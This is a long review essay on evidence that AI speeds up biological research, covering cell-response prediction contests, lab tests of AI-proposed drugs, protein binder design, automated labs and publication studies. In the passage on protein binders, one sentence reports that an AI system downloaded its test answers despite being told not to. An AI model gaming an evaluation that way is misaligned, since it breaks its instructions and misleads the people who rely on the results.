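The contest ran into the scoring problem almost at once, according to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*. It used three measures: whether a team's predictions for different genes could be told apart, whether the team identified the right changed genes, and the average error across all genes. Almost every model had a larger average error than the baseline. Because there was no extra penalty for falling further below the baseline, the leaders stopped trying to reduce that error. One of the other measures rewarded exaggerated predictions. *Arc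 Virtual Cell Challenge part 2*, by gmdbioinformatics, reports that some entrants found that random data, transformed in certain ways, could score better than the top models.

CASP never had this problem to the same degree, because exaggerating a protein's shape moves its atoms to the wrong places. The Arc Institute responded by adding a prize based on seven measures. It concluded that the models did not yet consistently beat naive baselines. The team that won the main prize had found the same thing, and gave its model simple averages as extra inputs.

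The 2026 round was harder and closer to what biologists need. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) notes that many important cells are difficult or impossible to perturb directly, including rare cell types and diseased cells that do not survive well outside the body. So the organisers chose six cell lines, three for practice and three for the final, and gave teams only the untreated cells and a list of genes. They released no training data, but teams could use any they had. They also expanded the score to six measures.

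The sequencing company Illumina won with a score of 0.440, according to DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026). FlowState, a team of two independent researchers, came second with 0.335, and the drug company Xaira came third with 0.326. Second and seventh place were 0.02 points apart, a small margin given that changing how a model turned its average prediction into predictions for individual cells could alter its score by 0.004.

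The top five teams all started from earlier experiments that had turned down the same genes in other cells, and adjusted those results for the new cell line. They could do this because public screens of two common cell lines already covered 298 of the 300 genes. Even Xaira, which had trained a large foundation model on more than 37 million cells, combined the model's output with earlier experimental results and then corrected it statistically.

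The models predicted the part of a response that cells share well, but they predicted the differences between cell types poorly. The Arc Institute found that, in the ten best entries from the practice stage, predictions for the same gene in different cell lines had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, while the measured responses had a similarity of only 0.55. Noise may explain some of this gap, because it makes real measurements look less alike. If repeats of the same experiment agreed with a correlation of 0.8, noise alone would reduce a true similarity of 0.69 to 0.55, but 0.69 is still below the similarity of the models' predictions.

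The models also predicted too many changes. A typical perturbation in the practice cells significantly changed 22 to 44 genes, while Illumina's model predicted about 500. A biologist who followed up on those predictions would spend most of their time on false positives. David Burke, who advises the Arc Institute on AI, said that the models did not yet add much to a measurement taken directly from another cell line.

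### The best results at the end of 2026

A stronger result came on 1 December. *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026) describes CellGemma, a language model that Google DeepMind and the University of Pennsylvania trained on more than 564 million cell profiles. The researchers then refined it with ten datasets covering 15,905 perturbations in 235 cell lines. They trained it to predict how each response differs from the average response, so it could not do well just by learning the average.

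Across 32 tests on held-out data, CellGemma recovered 49% of the achievable signal, compared with 33% for predicting the average response and 31% for the best earlier model of similar breadth. It was the only broad model to beat the average, and it recovered about a quarter of the signal that the average missed. This is real progress on the problem that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues identified, but it is far from AlphaFold's accuracy.

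Wang and colleagues also used CellGemma to choose experiments. They wanted thyroid cancer cells to display more of the protein GPNMB, so that engineered immune cells could find and kill them. They used the model to screen 15,000 compounds on a computer. In laboratory tests of compounds that were not in the model's data, some raised GPNMB and helped the immune cells, although the effects varied between cell lines.

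A model can help choose which compounds to test long before it can replace a laboratory. Suppose its predictions for 15,000 compounds have a correlation of 0.5 with the results in cells, both follow bell curves, and a hit is any compound in the true top 1%. Testing 100 compounds at random would find one hit on average, while testing the model's top 100 would find about 15. The laboratory would still miss about 135 of the 150 hits, and each test would take as long as before.

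General-purpose AI models can also predict responses by reasoning from what they have read. *Towards Autonomous Mechanistic Reasoning in Virtual Cells* (Jang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents explain how drugs would affect five cancer cell lines, then checked the gene changes the agents named against measurements. The system scored 0.53 out of 1, and its underlying model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 0.50 by itself. That model dates from 2025, so current ones may do considerably better.

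### Whether more perturbation data helps

Training on more perturbations seems to help, but how much depends on what is new to the model.

| What is new | Effect of more perturbation data | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The gene | Clear gain if someone has perturbed it in another cell line | Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues |
| The cell line | Probable gain, mostly for the shared part of the response | DeepTech, Wang and colleagues |
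| The pair of genes | Unknown, since no model beat addition after training on 62 pairs | Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues |

Illumina's win looks like the best evidence that large datasets help, but the contest cannot separate the effect of the data from that of the method. Illumina's model drew on the company's Billion Cell Atlas, which records perturbations in more than 200 disease-related cell lines. It also used a different method, which weighted earlier experiments by how relevant and consistent they were. Illumina (2026) credits the atlas in its announcement, but the company sells sequencing machines, so it benefits if others conclude that they need more data.

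The other teams' results suggest that success depends on more than the amount of data. FlowState used only public data, but its two members worked hard to make 222 datasets from 128 studies comparable. They finished just ahead of Xaira, which had a large private collection. AI researchers could do this cleaning in bulk, which supports the hope that they could recover more from the disorganised archives Lowe complains about.

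In a controlled test, Illumina could train the same model on 10, 50 and 200 of its cell lines and measure how well each version predicted the responses of lines it had never seen. If the error kept falling steadily, the company could estimate how many lines the model would need to make accurate predictions. The useful measure would be the error on the part of the response specific to each cell type, since a model can learn the shared part from a few lines.

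Funders have committed money before such a test has been done. Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026) announced that Biohub, US government agencies and technology companies would commit $1.8 billion to produce and share data for these models. The announcement includes datasets that had already cost the government more than $500 million. The $1.8 billion is about a tenth of the estimated value of the structures used to train AlphaFold, though measuring a cell costs much less than solving a structure.

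### Too little data, the wrong data or a real limit

These tests give little support to the strongest version of the complexity argument, which holds that cells are unpredictable however much anyone measures. In the K562 experiment, only about 4% of the measurements for pairs of genes differed clearly from the sum of the two genes' separate effects. If those pairs are typical, adding separate effects would predict most combinations well. The remaining few per cent may still matter a great deal in medicine, because a drug combination is most valuable when two drugs do more together than the sum of their effects.

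CellGemma's score supports the same conclusion. Researchers usually estimate the achievable signal from how closely repeats of an experiment agree. If that method was used here, the 51% of the signal that CellGemma missed would appear again in another repeat, so a better model or better data could in principle capture it.

A shortage of data explains part of the failure, but the kind of data matters more than the number of cells. Data from hundreds of millions of untreated cells are easy to collect but contribute little. Data from perturbed cells help more but may still record the wrong thing. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* calls RNA "only a fingerprint" of a cell's hidden state. Most datasets measure RNA only once, in cells growing by themselves in a dish. Two cell lines could have similar RNA and still respond differently because their proteins differ. In that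 case, more RNA data from the same cells would not help, but measuring proteins in a few hundred of the cases that models get wrong might. Bunne and Regev concede that many molecules remain very hard to measure and that models cannot yet match laboratory experiments in the most demanding settings.

The complexity argument is strongest for cells that researchers cannot easily perturb, such as neurons in an ageing human brain. With cell lines in a dish, researchers can keep collecting data until the models improve, and robots may speed this up. They cannot do this with the neurons, so a model has to apply what it learned from other cells. To do that, it must predict how one cell type differs from another, which is the task the models in the 2026 contest did worst at.

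## AI-proposed ideas tested in the laboratory

No model can yet reliably predict how a cell will respond, so people still have to test an AI's ideas in the laboratory. Several groups did so in 2025 and 2026. Most of their results are in vitro, but one very small company has run tests in mice. The two best-known systems are Co-Scientist, from Google, and Robin, from FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco. *Nature* published papers on both in May 2026. In the journal's press summary on Nature Asia, both teams stress that a scientist would always be involved.

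### Leukaemia drugs from Co-Scientist

Co-Scientist is a group of agents that run on Google's Gemini models. Some propose hypotheses, others criticize them, and another ranks them by comparing them in pairs. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) gave it a list of 2,300 approved drugs and asked which might treat any of 34 types of cancer. They then tested its suggestions for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, in the laboratory.

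Oncologists picked five drugs from the 30 top-ranked suggestions, and three of the five harmed leukaemia cells in a dish. The most potent was binimetinib, an existing melanoma drug, which halved growth in most of the cell lines at a concentration of about 2 nanomolar.

But doctors had already tried binimetinib against this leukaemia in a phase II trial, where the drug alone did little for heavily treated patients whose disease had returned or resisted other drugs. It still gave the best laboratory result, and we can learn more from this about how well cell lines predict patients' responses than about the AI. Co-Scientist suggested giving the drug to newly diagnosed patients instead. When the team later asked which patients would suit it best, Co-Scientist picked frail people who had already had many treatments, much like those in the failed trial. The reason it gave was that binimetinib would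 not interact badly with the antifungal medicines such patients often take.

The second test was harder. The team asked for candidates with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia and gave Co-Scientist no expert feedback. Experts chose three from its list. Two had little effect, and the third, a compound called KIRA6, gave these results:

| Cell line | Type | Concentration that halves growth (nanomolar) | Compared with the control |
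|---|---|---|---|
| KG-1a | Leukaemia | 10 | 18 times lower |
| NOMO-1 | Leukaemia | 144 | Slightly lower |
| TK6 | Control, not leukaemia | 180 | – |
| HL-60 | Leukaemia | 870 | 5 times higher |
| MOLM-13 | Leukaemia | 1,750 | 10 times higher |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasize the 18-fold gap between KG-1a and the control cells. They suggest that KIRA6 may work best against leukaemias made up of primitive, stem-like cells, which is reasonable but rests on one cell line. In two of the four leukaemia lines, however, KIRA6 was less toxic to the cancer than to the control cells, so a dose that worked against those leukaemias might do more harm than good.

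They also tested seven drug combinations. Most of the drugs reinforced one another in MOLM-13 cells, but some worked against each other in KG-1a cells. Choosing combinations well would be valuable because 2,300 drugs make about 2.6 million possible pairs, too many to test.

None of this shows how much Co-Scientist added, because the team did not test drugs chosen in some other way. Many drugs kill cancer cells in a dish. If one in five of the drugs an oncologist might try would pass this test, three of them picked at random would include at least one success 49% of the time. The team could also have tested 20 random drugs and 20 that experts had picked without AI. This would have taken little extra work, because a test like this usually takes only a few days once the cells are growing.

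Researchers also used Co-Scientist to study liver fibrosis, the buildup of scar tissue after long-term injury. It suggested targeting three kinds of protein that affect how cells switch genes on and off. Drugs against two of them reduced scarring in organoids, tiny pieces of human liver tissue grown in the laboratory. One of these drugs, vorinostat, is already sold to treat a cancer. Thakur (2026), in *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next*, notes that these organoids contain several types of cell but reproduce only some features of a liver.

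The project offers some evidence on how well agents can rank their own ideas, which matters a great deal when tests are slow. Across 203 research goals, Co-Scientist's hypotheses scored higher the longer it ran, with no sign of levelling off, but those scores came from its own tournament. Experts also ranked the output of four AI systems on 11 problems, from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but a random order would give an average of 2.5. The models dated from early 2025, and Gottweis and colleagues expect newer ones to do substantially better.

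### A hypothesis that a laboratory had already confirmed

Some pieces of DNA move between bacteria and carry genes for antibiotic resistance. A group that included researchers at Imperial College London found by experiment how one family of these pieces, called cf-PICIs, had spread to so many species. Before publishing the answer, they gave Co-Scientist a little background and asked it the same question.

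Two days later, the AI ranked the correct hypothesis first. The pieces of DNA travel in a protein shell that can attach to the tails of different phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. A new tail lets the shell enter a new species of bacteria.

This is a better test than the leukaemia work in one respect, because the answer existed but had not yet been published. CASP, the protein contest, uses the same principle. But this is only one case, and the researchers posed the question knowing that it had an answer and roughly what kind of background would help. Repeating the test with fifty unpublished findings from different laboratories would give a success rate.

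Co-Scientist's two days covered only the thinking that led to the hypothesis. The laboratory had already done the experiments that showed it was true. If Co-Scientist had come first, the researchers would still have needed those experiments, but they would have saved the time they spent on wrong ideas, which could be a few weeks or several years.

### Robin and macular degeneration

Robin takes part in more of the research cycle because it also analyses results and uses them to choose the next experiment. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (*Robin*, 2025) applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness in rich countries.

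Robin went through 151 papers and listed ten processes that might drive the disease. It chose to target a layer of support cells behind the retina that normally swallow and break down debris, because a drug that made them swallow more might slow the disease. After searching about 400 more papers, Robin proposed 30 existing drugs and ranked them, and FutureHouse's researchers tested the top five. One of them, Y-27632, made the cells swallow more. Robin then recommended measuring gene activity in the treated cells, and found that a gene for pumping fats out of the cell had become three times as active. In a second round, the researchers tested ten more drugs. The best was ripasudil, which Japanese doctors already use for glaucoma.

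Cells spent an hour with the drug and three hours with fluorescent beads. A machine then measured how many beads they had taken up, compared with cells that received only the solvent. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) reports that the whole project took two and a half months, from the first idea for the software to the submission of the paper. The project moved this fast because the drugs could be bought, the cells were easy to grow and each result took an afternoon. Testing a drug in ageing animals would have taken far longer with the same software.

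The size of the effect depends on who analysed the data. Robin's analysis found that ripasudil increased bead uptake 7.5-fold, while a human analysis of the same experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. Analysts have to decide which cells to discard as dead or damaged, and different choices can give very different answers. Robin can run an analysis ten times and take the consensus, but this won't help if it makes the same poor choice in most of the runs.

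The researchers also changed the experiment by feeding the cells beads, because those were available, instead of the fragments of light-sensing cells that Robin had suggested. Such fragments are close to what the cells clear away in the eye. A drug that helps cells swallow beads may not help them digest real debris, and neither effect would show that the drug preserves patients' sight.

The version in *Nature* adds tests on cells taken directly from human donors. It also adds a second compound, KL001, which acts on the cells' daily clock and which nobody had used in people or proposed for this disease. The abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it’s happening)* (2026) quotes, describes Robin as the first AI system to "autonomously discover and validate" new drug candidates. "Autonomously" somewhat overstates Robin's role, since people did all the physical work.

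FutureHouse's researchers were more modest in The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, where they said this was not yet a "move-37" moment, a reference to a famously original move by the Go program AlphaGo. Robin's search had turned up a paper showing that Y-27632 helps these cells swallow more, and Robin connected it with other scientists' suggestion that drugs of the same type be used for the wet form of the disease.

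Connections like this can go unnoticed for a long time. Ghareeb and colleagues give the example of dabrafenib, a cancer drug that also protects hearing. Scientists understood how it acts on cells by 2010 but discovered its effect on hearing only ten years later, by screening large numbers of compounds. This is the best support in either project for Amodei's claim that smarter scientists could make discoveries from what biologists already know. AI researchers could look for every such connection among existing drugs, many of which have known safety records. Ghareeb and colleagues have also published Robin's proposals for ten more diseases. Testing all ten in a laboratory, and reporting the failures too, would show much more clearly how often Robin is right.

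### Proteins and cell therapies designed with Claude

Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, from August 2026, describes using the company's models to design binders, small proteins that stick to a chosen target. The models succeeded against 14 of 15 targets. Two outside laboratories tested the proteins, and 22% to 35% of the designs bound to their target, depending on the set-up. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the results, puts the usual rate at 10% to 15%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*.

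On those figures, a laboratory would need to test three to five designs for each binder it found, instead of seven to ten. This directly measures how far better thinking can replace experiments, and it suggests that the number of tests could be cut by between a third and nearly three-quarters. The evidence is weaker than a fair trial would provide, because the usual rate comes from other projects with other targets. Anthropic also compared some designs with entries to public contests. Pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* reports that Claude had access to the earlier entries in four of the six contests, though it was instructed not to start from existing binders. Such an instruction is a weak safeguard, since the system that Queen and colleagues built downloaded its test answers despite a similar instruction. Anthropic adds that making a strong binder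 is only the first step towards a drug.

Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (October 2026) describes the company's work with six drug developers. Three of the projects produced laboratory results, and 龙's *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药* gives the figures. Divergence Labs wants to treat food allergies by removing IgE, the antibody that triggers them, from immune cells. BigHat Biosciences uses an automated laboratory to improve antibodies. Generate Biomedicines is trying to extend CAR-T therapy, which works mainly against blood cancers, to solid tumours.

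| Company | What Claude did | What the laboratory found | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence Labs | Produced about 35,000 antibody designs in a month, with little human help | 3 designs bound IgE, and 20 stripped it off cells | The standard drug, which 3 of the 20 beat |
| BigHat Biosciences | Re-analysed the raw data with researchers partway through a project that tested about 1,010 variants in ten weeks | One antibody bound over 10 times more strongly, one withstood 18°C more heat, and one clumped over 100 times more slowly | Earlier versions of the molecules |
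| Generate Biomedicines | Helped six scientists redesign a piece of the therapy's genetic instructions | A piece about 70% shorter gave cells about 10 times as many receptors, and they killed tumour cells better and stayed active longer | The standard version |

The number of designs, 35,000, is a poor measure of progress. The 23 successes would be a hit rate of 0.07% if Divergence had tested every design, but 2.3% if it had tested 1,000, which might be quite good for a difficult task. The three designs that beat the standard drug are more interesting. The company still has to combine the two functions in one molecule and show that the molecule is safe in an animal, where removing IgE too roughly could set off a reaction.

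BigHat's laboratory tested about 100 variants a week, and laboratories of this kind were already improving antibodies before Claude existed, so showing how much Claude contributed would take a second project without it. Midway through the project, Claude and the researchers re-analysed the data, then changed both the measurements they relied on and the way they ran the experiments. That change is a better sign of Claude's contribution than the final numbers. By Scannell and Bosley's arithmetic, a better test can be worth more than a much longer list of candidates.

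Generate's result is closest to what a treatment has to do, because it includes killing tumour cells. But tumours in the body can suppress or keep out immune cells in ways that are hard to copy in a dish.

刘 (2026), in *一家“一人药企”被Anthropic收购，AI巨头为何纷纷杀入制药业？*, points out that none of these results shows that AI makes drugs more likely to succeed in patients. Anthropic also chose which results to publish, and did so in the week it filed the prospectus for its share sale. Several of the gains are for the best of many variants, which will look impressive even when the typical variant is no better than before. A count of every project the partners started with Claude, including those they dropped, would be more informative than any of the tenfold improvements.

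### Mithril Medicine and the months AI can remove

Anthropic's report describes Mithril Medicine, a company with one full-time employee. Cody Tranbarger founded it to work on two rare childhood muscular dystrophies, diseases that waste the muscles. He hired 11 outside laboratories to do the experiments and used Claude to manage their contracts, shipments and schedules. In less than 18 months, he took a treatment for one of the diseases from an idea to tests in mice, with positive early results. Anthropic has since bought the company, and Tranbarger now works there. Trials in people could begin in late 2028 at the earliest.

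Some of the work on such a programme is much easier to speed up than the rest:

| Step | What sets the pace | What AI could save |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, choosing an approach, designing the treatment | Thinking | Most of the time |
| Finding laboratories, agreeing contracts, arranging shipments | People answering one another | Much of it, apart from each laboratory's own queue |
| Making the treatment | Chemistry and growing cells | Some, by getting the design right sooner |
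| Breeding mice with the disease | Three weeks of pregnancy and about two months to adulthood | Nothing, unless the mice already exist |
| Treating the mice and waiting for their muscles to change | The disease | Little, unless an early measurement predicts the outcome |
| Safety studies and production for human use | Months of dosing, and batches that must pass tests | Mostly paperwork and gaps between steps |

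Claude probably helped Mithril most with the second row. If a programme passes work from one laboratory to another ten times, and the next laboratory waits two weeks each time for a contract or a shipment, the delays add up to nearly five months. An agent that answers every message within minutes might remove most of them. Without it, 11 laboratories would all be waiting for a founder working alone.

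The schedule as a whole is less impressive, with no sign that AI has shortened the time from idea to first patient. Another 26 months separate Anthropic's announcement in October 2026 from the end of 2028, so getting from mouse results to a first patient takes longer than getting from the idea to the mouse results. The two stages together take as much as 44 months, compared with Sertkaya and Berger's average of 31.2 months for all non-clinical work. The comparison is rough, since their average covers ordinary drugs at companies with far more staff, and new treatments for muscle diseases may be harder to make.

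If trials and review then took the average of more than seven years, the treatment would reach patients around 2036. It could come earlier, because trials for rare diseases are often smaller and quicker.

Mithril is much better evidence for a rise in throughput, because one person ran a programme that would normally need a team. If AI lets a thousand people like Tranbarger do the same, many more rare diseases might get a programme, including those with too few patients to interest a large company. Their programmes would also need thousands of contracts with outside laboratories, which would soon run short of capacity. Those laboratories could expand, but only with more buildings, equipment and trained staff.

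Manufacturing chemists at Enveda, another of Anthropic's partners, had been spending up to 75% of their time on documents. In a test on 1,061 pages, Claude found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found and flagged seven more, and the time people spent on the review fell from over 25 hours to under three. Claude also drafted a regulatory document in four hours, where people usually take about three months. This saves the project three months only if all other work is waiting for the document. The company gains much less if a safety study still has ten weeks to run when the document is ready.

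### Robots that run the experiments

Copies of an AI model can do more of the thinking in research, and robots might add capacity for the physical work. OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that runs automated laboratories, tried combining the two in a project they reported in February 2026. GPT-5 designed the experiments and analyzed the results, and Ginkgo's robots carried out the experiments. They aimed to make a protein more cheaply in a "cell-free" mixture, which contains the machinery of cells but no living cells. The robots ran about 36,000 reactions over six rounds, and the cost per gram of protein fell to 40% below the best earlier result.

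No person could have mixed 36,000 reactions by hand in that time, but people still had to prepare and load the materials. The task also suited robots unusually well. The mixture works within hours because nothing has to grow, and the protein glows, so a machine can measure the yield in seconds. Better recipes for one protein may not work for another.

The A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes new materials, has been running for three years. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, reports that it works through experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Its robots mix powders, bake them and X-ray the products all night, but they can't always recover when a rack jams or a sample spills. The laboratory then messages a graduate student, who checks the cameras and tries to fix the problem remotely.

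Stoppages like these can cancel out most of a robot's speed. Suppose each step takes one minute and a jam stops work for eight hours, because it happens at night and somebody has to come in. With one jam per 1,000 steps, the laboratory works at about two-thirds of full speed. With one jam per 100 steps, it works at about a sixth, and doubling the speed of the robots would raise its output by only 9%. At that rate, an AI that could clear jams itself would raise output far more than faster robots would.

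The A-Lab also shows the risk of counting experiments as discoveries. In 2023 its team reported making dozens of new materials within days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the team later had to correct the paper. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in a review, *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, that automated laboratories should separately measure the actions they take, the experiments that prove valid, the progress of a whole project and the claims that independent tests confirm. A single figure such as "100 times faster" usually describes how fast a laboratory takes actions.

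Part of the difficulty is working out what happened in an experiment. Xu and colleagues explain that a change in a signal can come from the sample, from a machine that has drifted or from the measurement itself. Biologists often find the cause by noticing something they were not looking for. Rodriques, who leads FutureHouse, gives the example of the leaching rubber gasket that spoiled a project in his laboratory. In a passage that McCarty quotes, he writes that a robot would have needed to pick up the dish and notice an oily residue that should not have been there. McCarty doubted in 2024 that laboratories would automate most biology soon, because even common experiments often fail to repeat and somebody has to find out why. The students in Berkeley were still getting messages at night in 2026.

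AI companies are nevertheless moving into laboratory work. Anthropic has built a biology laboratory, 刘 reports, and OpenAI has bought Orchestra Bio, whose agents coordinate drug projects. An employee of XtalPi, a Chinese company that uses AI to develop drugs, told 刘 that predicting molecules is no longer what holds the industry back. The employee thinks pure AI companies lack private experimental data and the means to make and test what they design, and should work with companies that have them. XtalPi has an interest in promoting this view because it would like to be one of those partners.

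### Novices with an AI adviser

Laboratories could also add workers by hiring people with little training and having an AI guide them. A randomised trial published in 2026 tested something similar by having novices attempt a series of basic laboratory procedures with either language models and the internet or the internet alone. The novices with the models were not significantly more likely to complete the whole series, though they seemed to get somewhat further with some of the procedures.

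The result suggests that written advice is a poor substitute for practice, at least for beginners. Someone can read in a protocol that they should remove the liquid without disturbing the cells, but they learn how to do it by trying and making mistakes. However, the models were from mid-2025, and current ones are much stronger. An AI that watches through a camera and points out mistakes as they happen might also help far more than one that answers typed questions.

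### Making experiments cheaper and faster

McCarty thinks the larger gains will come from changing the experiments, and that one of the best ways to do this would be to make DNA cheaper. Reading a human genome cost $100 million in 2001 and $700 by 2021. The price of writing DNA fell much less, from about $20 a letter in 2000 to about $0.10, and it has been flat or rising since 2020. This is a problem for AI-designed proteins, because a laboratory usually has to buy the DNA for a protein before it can make and test it.

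A typical antibody fragment has about 250 amino acids, and each takes three letters of DNA, so the DNA for one design would cost $75 and the DNA for all 35,000 of Divergence's antibodies about $2.6 million. If the price fell another hundredfold, as McCarty hopes, the whole set would cost $26,000. Laboratories can already save money by ordering many short pieces together in a pool, but they then have to work out which design in the mixture produced which result.

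Equipment and labour also add to the cost of experiments. A machine for copying DNA costs between $1,500 and $50,000, and many scientists spend time finding ways around such prices instead of doing research. The researcher Adam Marblestone has proposed central facilities that make and test proteins for everyone. AI researchers would fit well into such a system, since they could send in designs and receive data without a laboratory of their own.

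McCarty also wants to speed up the biology itself. Laboratories could switch to faster-growing bacteria, trim the *E. coli* genome so that each cell has less to copy, or find ways to copy genes without living cells. The mixture that OpenAI and Ginkgo used avoids the wait in a similar way. Small improvements would add up because so many people use the same methods. If each of the 500,000 life scientists in the United States spent 100 hours a year copying genes, a method that was 10% faster would save them five million hours a year.

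AI researchers could work on all of this themselves, by designing better enzymes for writing DNA or choosing which parts of a genome to cut. Their designs would be quick to test, because bacteria grow fast and DNA is easy to measure. Cheaper DNA would let Divergence test all its designs, but it would hardly change Mithril's schedule, because the mice would still need months to grow up and show whether their muscles had improved.

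## Studies of scientists who have adopted AI

Many scientists already use AI, so researchers can compare these scientists' output with that of colleagues who don't, or with what they produced before adopting it. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an analysis of word choices that found AI-assisted writing in at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024. Studies of these scientists cover far more projects than the laboratory tests do, but their subjects are people using AI tools, not AI systems doing research alone. AI users publish more, but it is much harder to tell how much of the difference AI caused and whether the extra papers contain additional discoveries.

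### Users and non-users in 41 million papers

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) is the largest comparison. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine and four other natural sciences. Hao, Xu and colleagues trained a language model to identify which papers used AI, and it found about 311,000, or 0.75%. Many used older methods, such as programs that classify images, because most of the period came before chatbots.

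Scientists with AI papers published about three times as many papers a year as those without, and received nearly five times as many citations. Part of this gap comes from how Hao and colleagues define AI users. They count anyone with at least one paper that used AI, so scientists who publish more have more chances to qualify. If every paper had a 1% chance of using AI, someone with 50 papers would be about eight times as likely to count as a user as someone with five.

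In a fairer comparison, Hao and colleagues matched scientists who began using AI in the third year of their careers with others who had published about as much by then but never used AI. In their tenth year, the AI users published 9.61% more papers. This figure may still be too high, because the comparison group excludes anyone who took up AI later, and prolific scientists are more likely to have done so. Matching also cannot account for ambition or a generous grant, either of which might lead someone both to try AI early and to publish more.

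AI papers had an average of 5.6 authors, compared with 6.9 for other papers, and junior scientists accounted for most of the difference. AI may be doing work that students used to do. But papers that analyse data also need fewer people than papers that report laboratory work, which could explain the smaller teams.

### Language models and the number of manuscripts

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies scientists who use AI to write, and reports results for biology separately. It covers 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from 2018 to mid-2024, including 221,000 from bioRxiv, a biology repository. A program estimated from the words in each abstract whether a language model had helped write it. The study treats an author's first abstract flagged as AI-assisted as the date of adoption, then compares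 the author's output before and after that date with that of similar non-users.

On bioRxiv, authors' output of papers rose by 52.9% after they adopted AI. It rose by 89.3% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, many of whom probably find writing in English slow. This suggests that much of the gain came from faster writing. If so, some of the extra papers may describe experiments that the authors would have done anyway but not written up, or would have reported in fewer papers.

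*Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) describes a flaw in the dating method. Suppose a biologist posts an average of one preprint a month, at random times, and the program flags 20% of them as AI-assisted. The month before the first flagged preprint cannot contain a flagged one, so it averages 0.8 preprints. Later months average one, so the biologist's output appears to rise by 25% even though the underlying rate has not changed.

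Renault and colleagues repeated the analysis on arXiv, a repository used mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science. They then replaced the AI detector with rules unrelated to AI, such as flagging any abstract with the word "data", "paper" or "find", and found an equally large apparent rise. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) replied in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* that the distortion is real but too small to explain their result. They also tried other comparisons that avoid the distortion, and the table lists two of these below the original method.

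| Comparison | Apparent rise in output | Apparent rise when AI could not be the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Original dating method, repeated on arXiv | 43% | 45% with common words, 35% with random flags, 12% before ChatGPT existed |
| Adopters' output in early 2024 against early 2022 | 17% to 25% | None |
| New adopters against people who had not yet adopted AI | 7% | None detectable |

The 7% estimate is probably too low, because some people in the comparison group started using AI soon afterwards. The higher estimates may include a general rise in preprints between 2022 and 2024. Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim that AI caused any of these increases, since the people who adopted it may have been about to publish more anyway. The critique did not cover bioRxiv, but the 52.9% for biology relies on the same dating method and is probably inflated too. But all these figures reflect the use of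 models from 2023 and early 2024, and current models can do much more than improve a draft.

### Polished writing and reviewers' time

Kusumegi and colleagues also examined whether good writing still indicates good research. They measured the complexity of writing by sentence and word length, and used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference as a rough sign of quality. Papers written without AI were more likely to be published when their writing was more complex, while AI-assisted papers were less likely to be. They found this reversal on bioRxiv and two other repositories, and in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference.

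Publication is an imperfect test, because good papers can take more than a year to get through review. But the result makes sense. Polished text used to take effort, so it was a sign that the authors had taken care, and now authors with weak results can produce it too.

Reviewers are therefore losing a quick way to sort papers just as they receive more of them. Suppose a field's reviewers can carefully read 1,000 manuscripts a year and receive 1,000, of which 200 are important. AI then adds 500 manuscripts, including 50 important ones. If the reviewers cannot tell in advance which manuscripts to read, they will find about 167 of the 250 important ones, down from the 200 they found before.

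In *AI won't fix a broken system*, Requarth quotes an analysis that compares speeding up science with AI to adding lanes to a road when a tollbooth is causing the traffic jam. AI could also ease the bottleneck by checking manuscripts, as the agents that reviewed one another's studies for a few cents did. Universities and funders could reduce the pressure by not rewarding researchers for the number of papers they publish. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that several international declarations had asked institutions to reward replication and reviewing instead, before language models arrived.

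### AlphaFold and experimental work

Protein structures are a better measure of progress than papers, because each experimental structure is a specific finding that other scientists can check. In November 2025, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson of the Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy, published *AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2*. They used citations to identify researchers who had built on AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, and compared them with other structural biologists.

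The AlphaFold group submitted 45% to 49% more experimental structures, though each researcher published only 2.5% more papers. Patents were 23% to 34% more likely to cite the group's work. Papers linked to AlphaFold were about twice as likely as other structural biology papers to be cited in clinical articles, but there was no significant effect on clinical citations for individual researchers or laboratories. When Google DeepMind (2025) publicized the study, it reported the first clinical result but not the second. DeepMind supported the study, although the Innovation Growth Lab says it kept full control of the methods.

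Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found much less change across the whole field. They counted experimental structures deposited from 2017 to early 2024, excluding near-duplicates and proteins from the Covid-19 virus. The rate hardly changed after DeepMind released AlphaFold's predictions in July 2021. If a third of structural biologists had used AlphaFold and it had made each of them 45% more productive, the total would have risen by about 15%.

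The most likely explanation is that productive researchers adopted AlphaFold first. Hill and Stein cite a study by Yu that found this among structural biologists. AlphaFold's users may also have switched to harder proteins, which would hide some of the gain.

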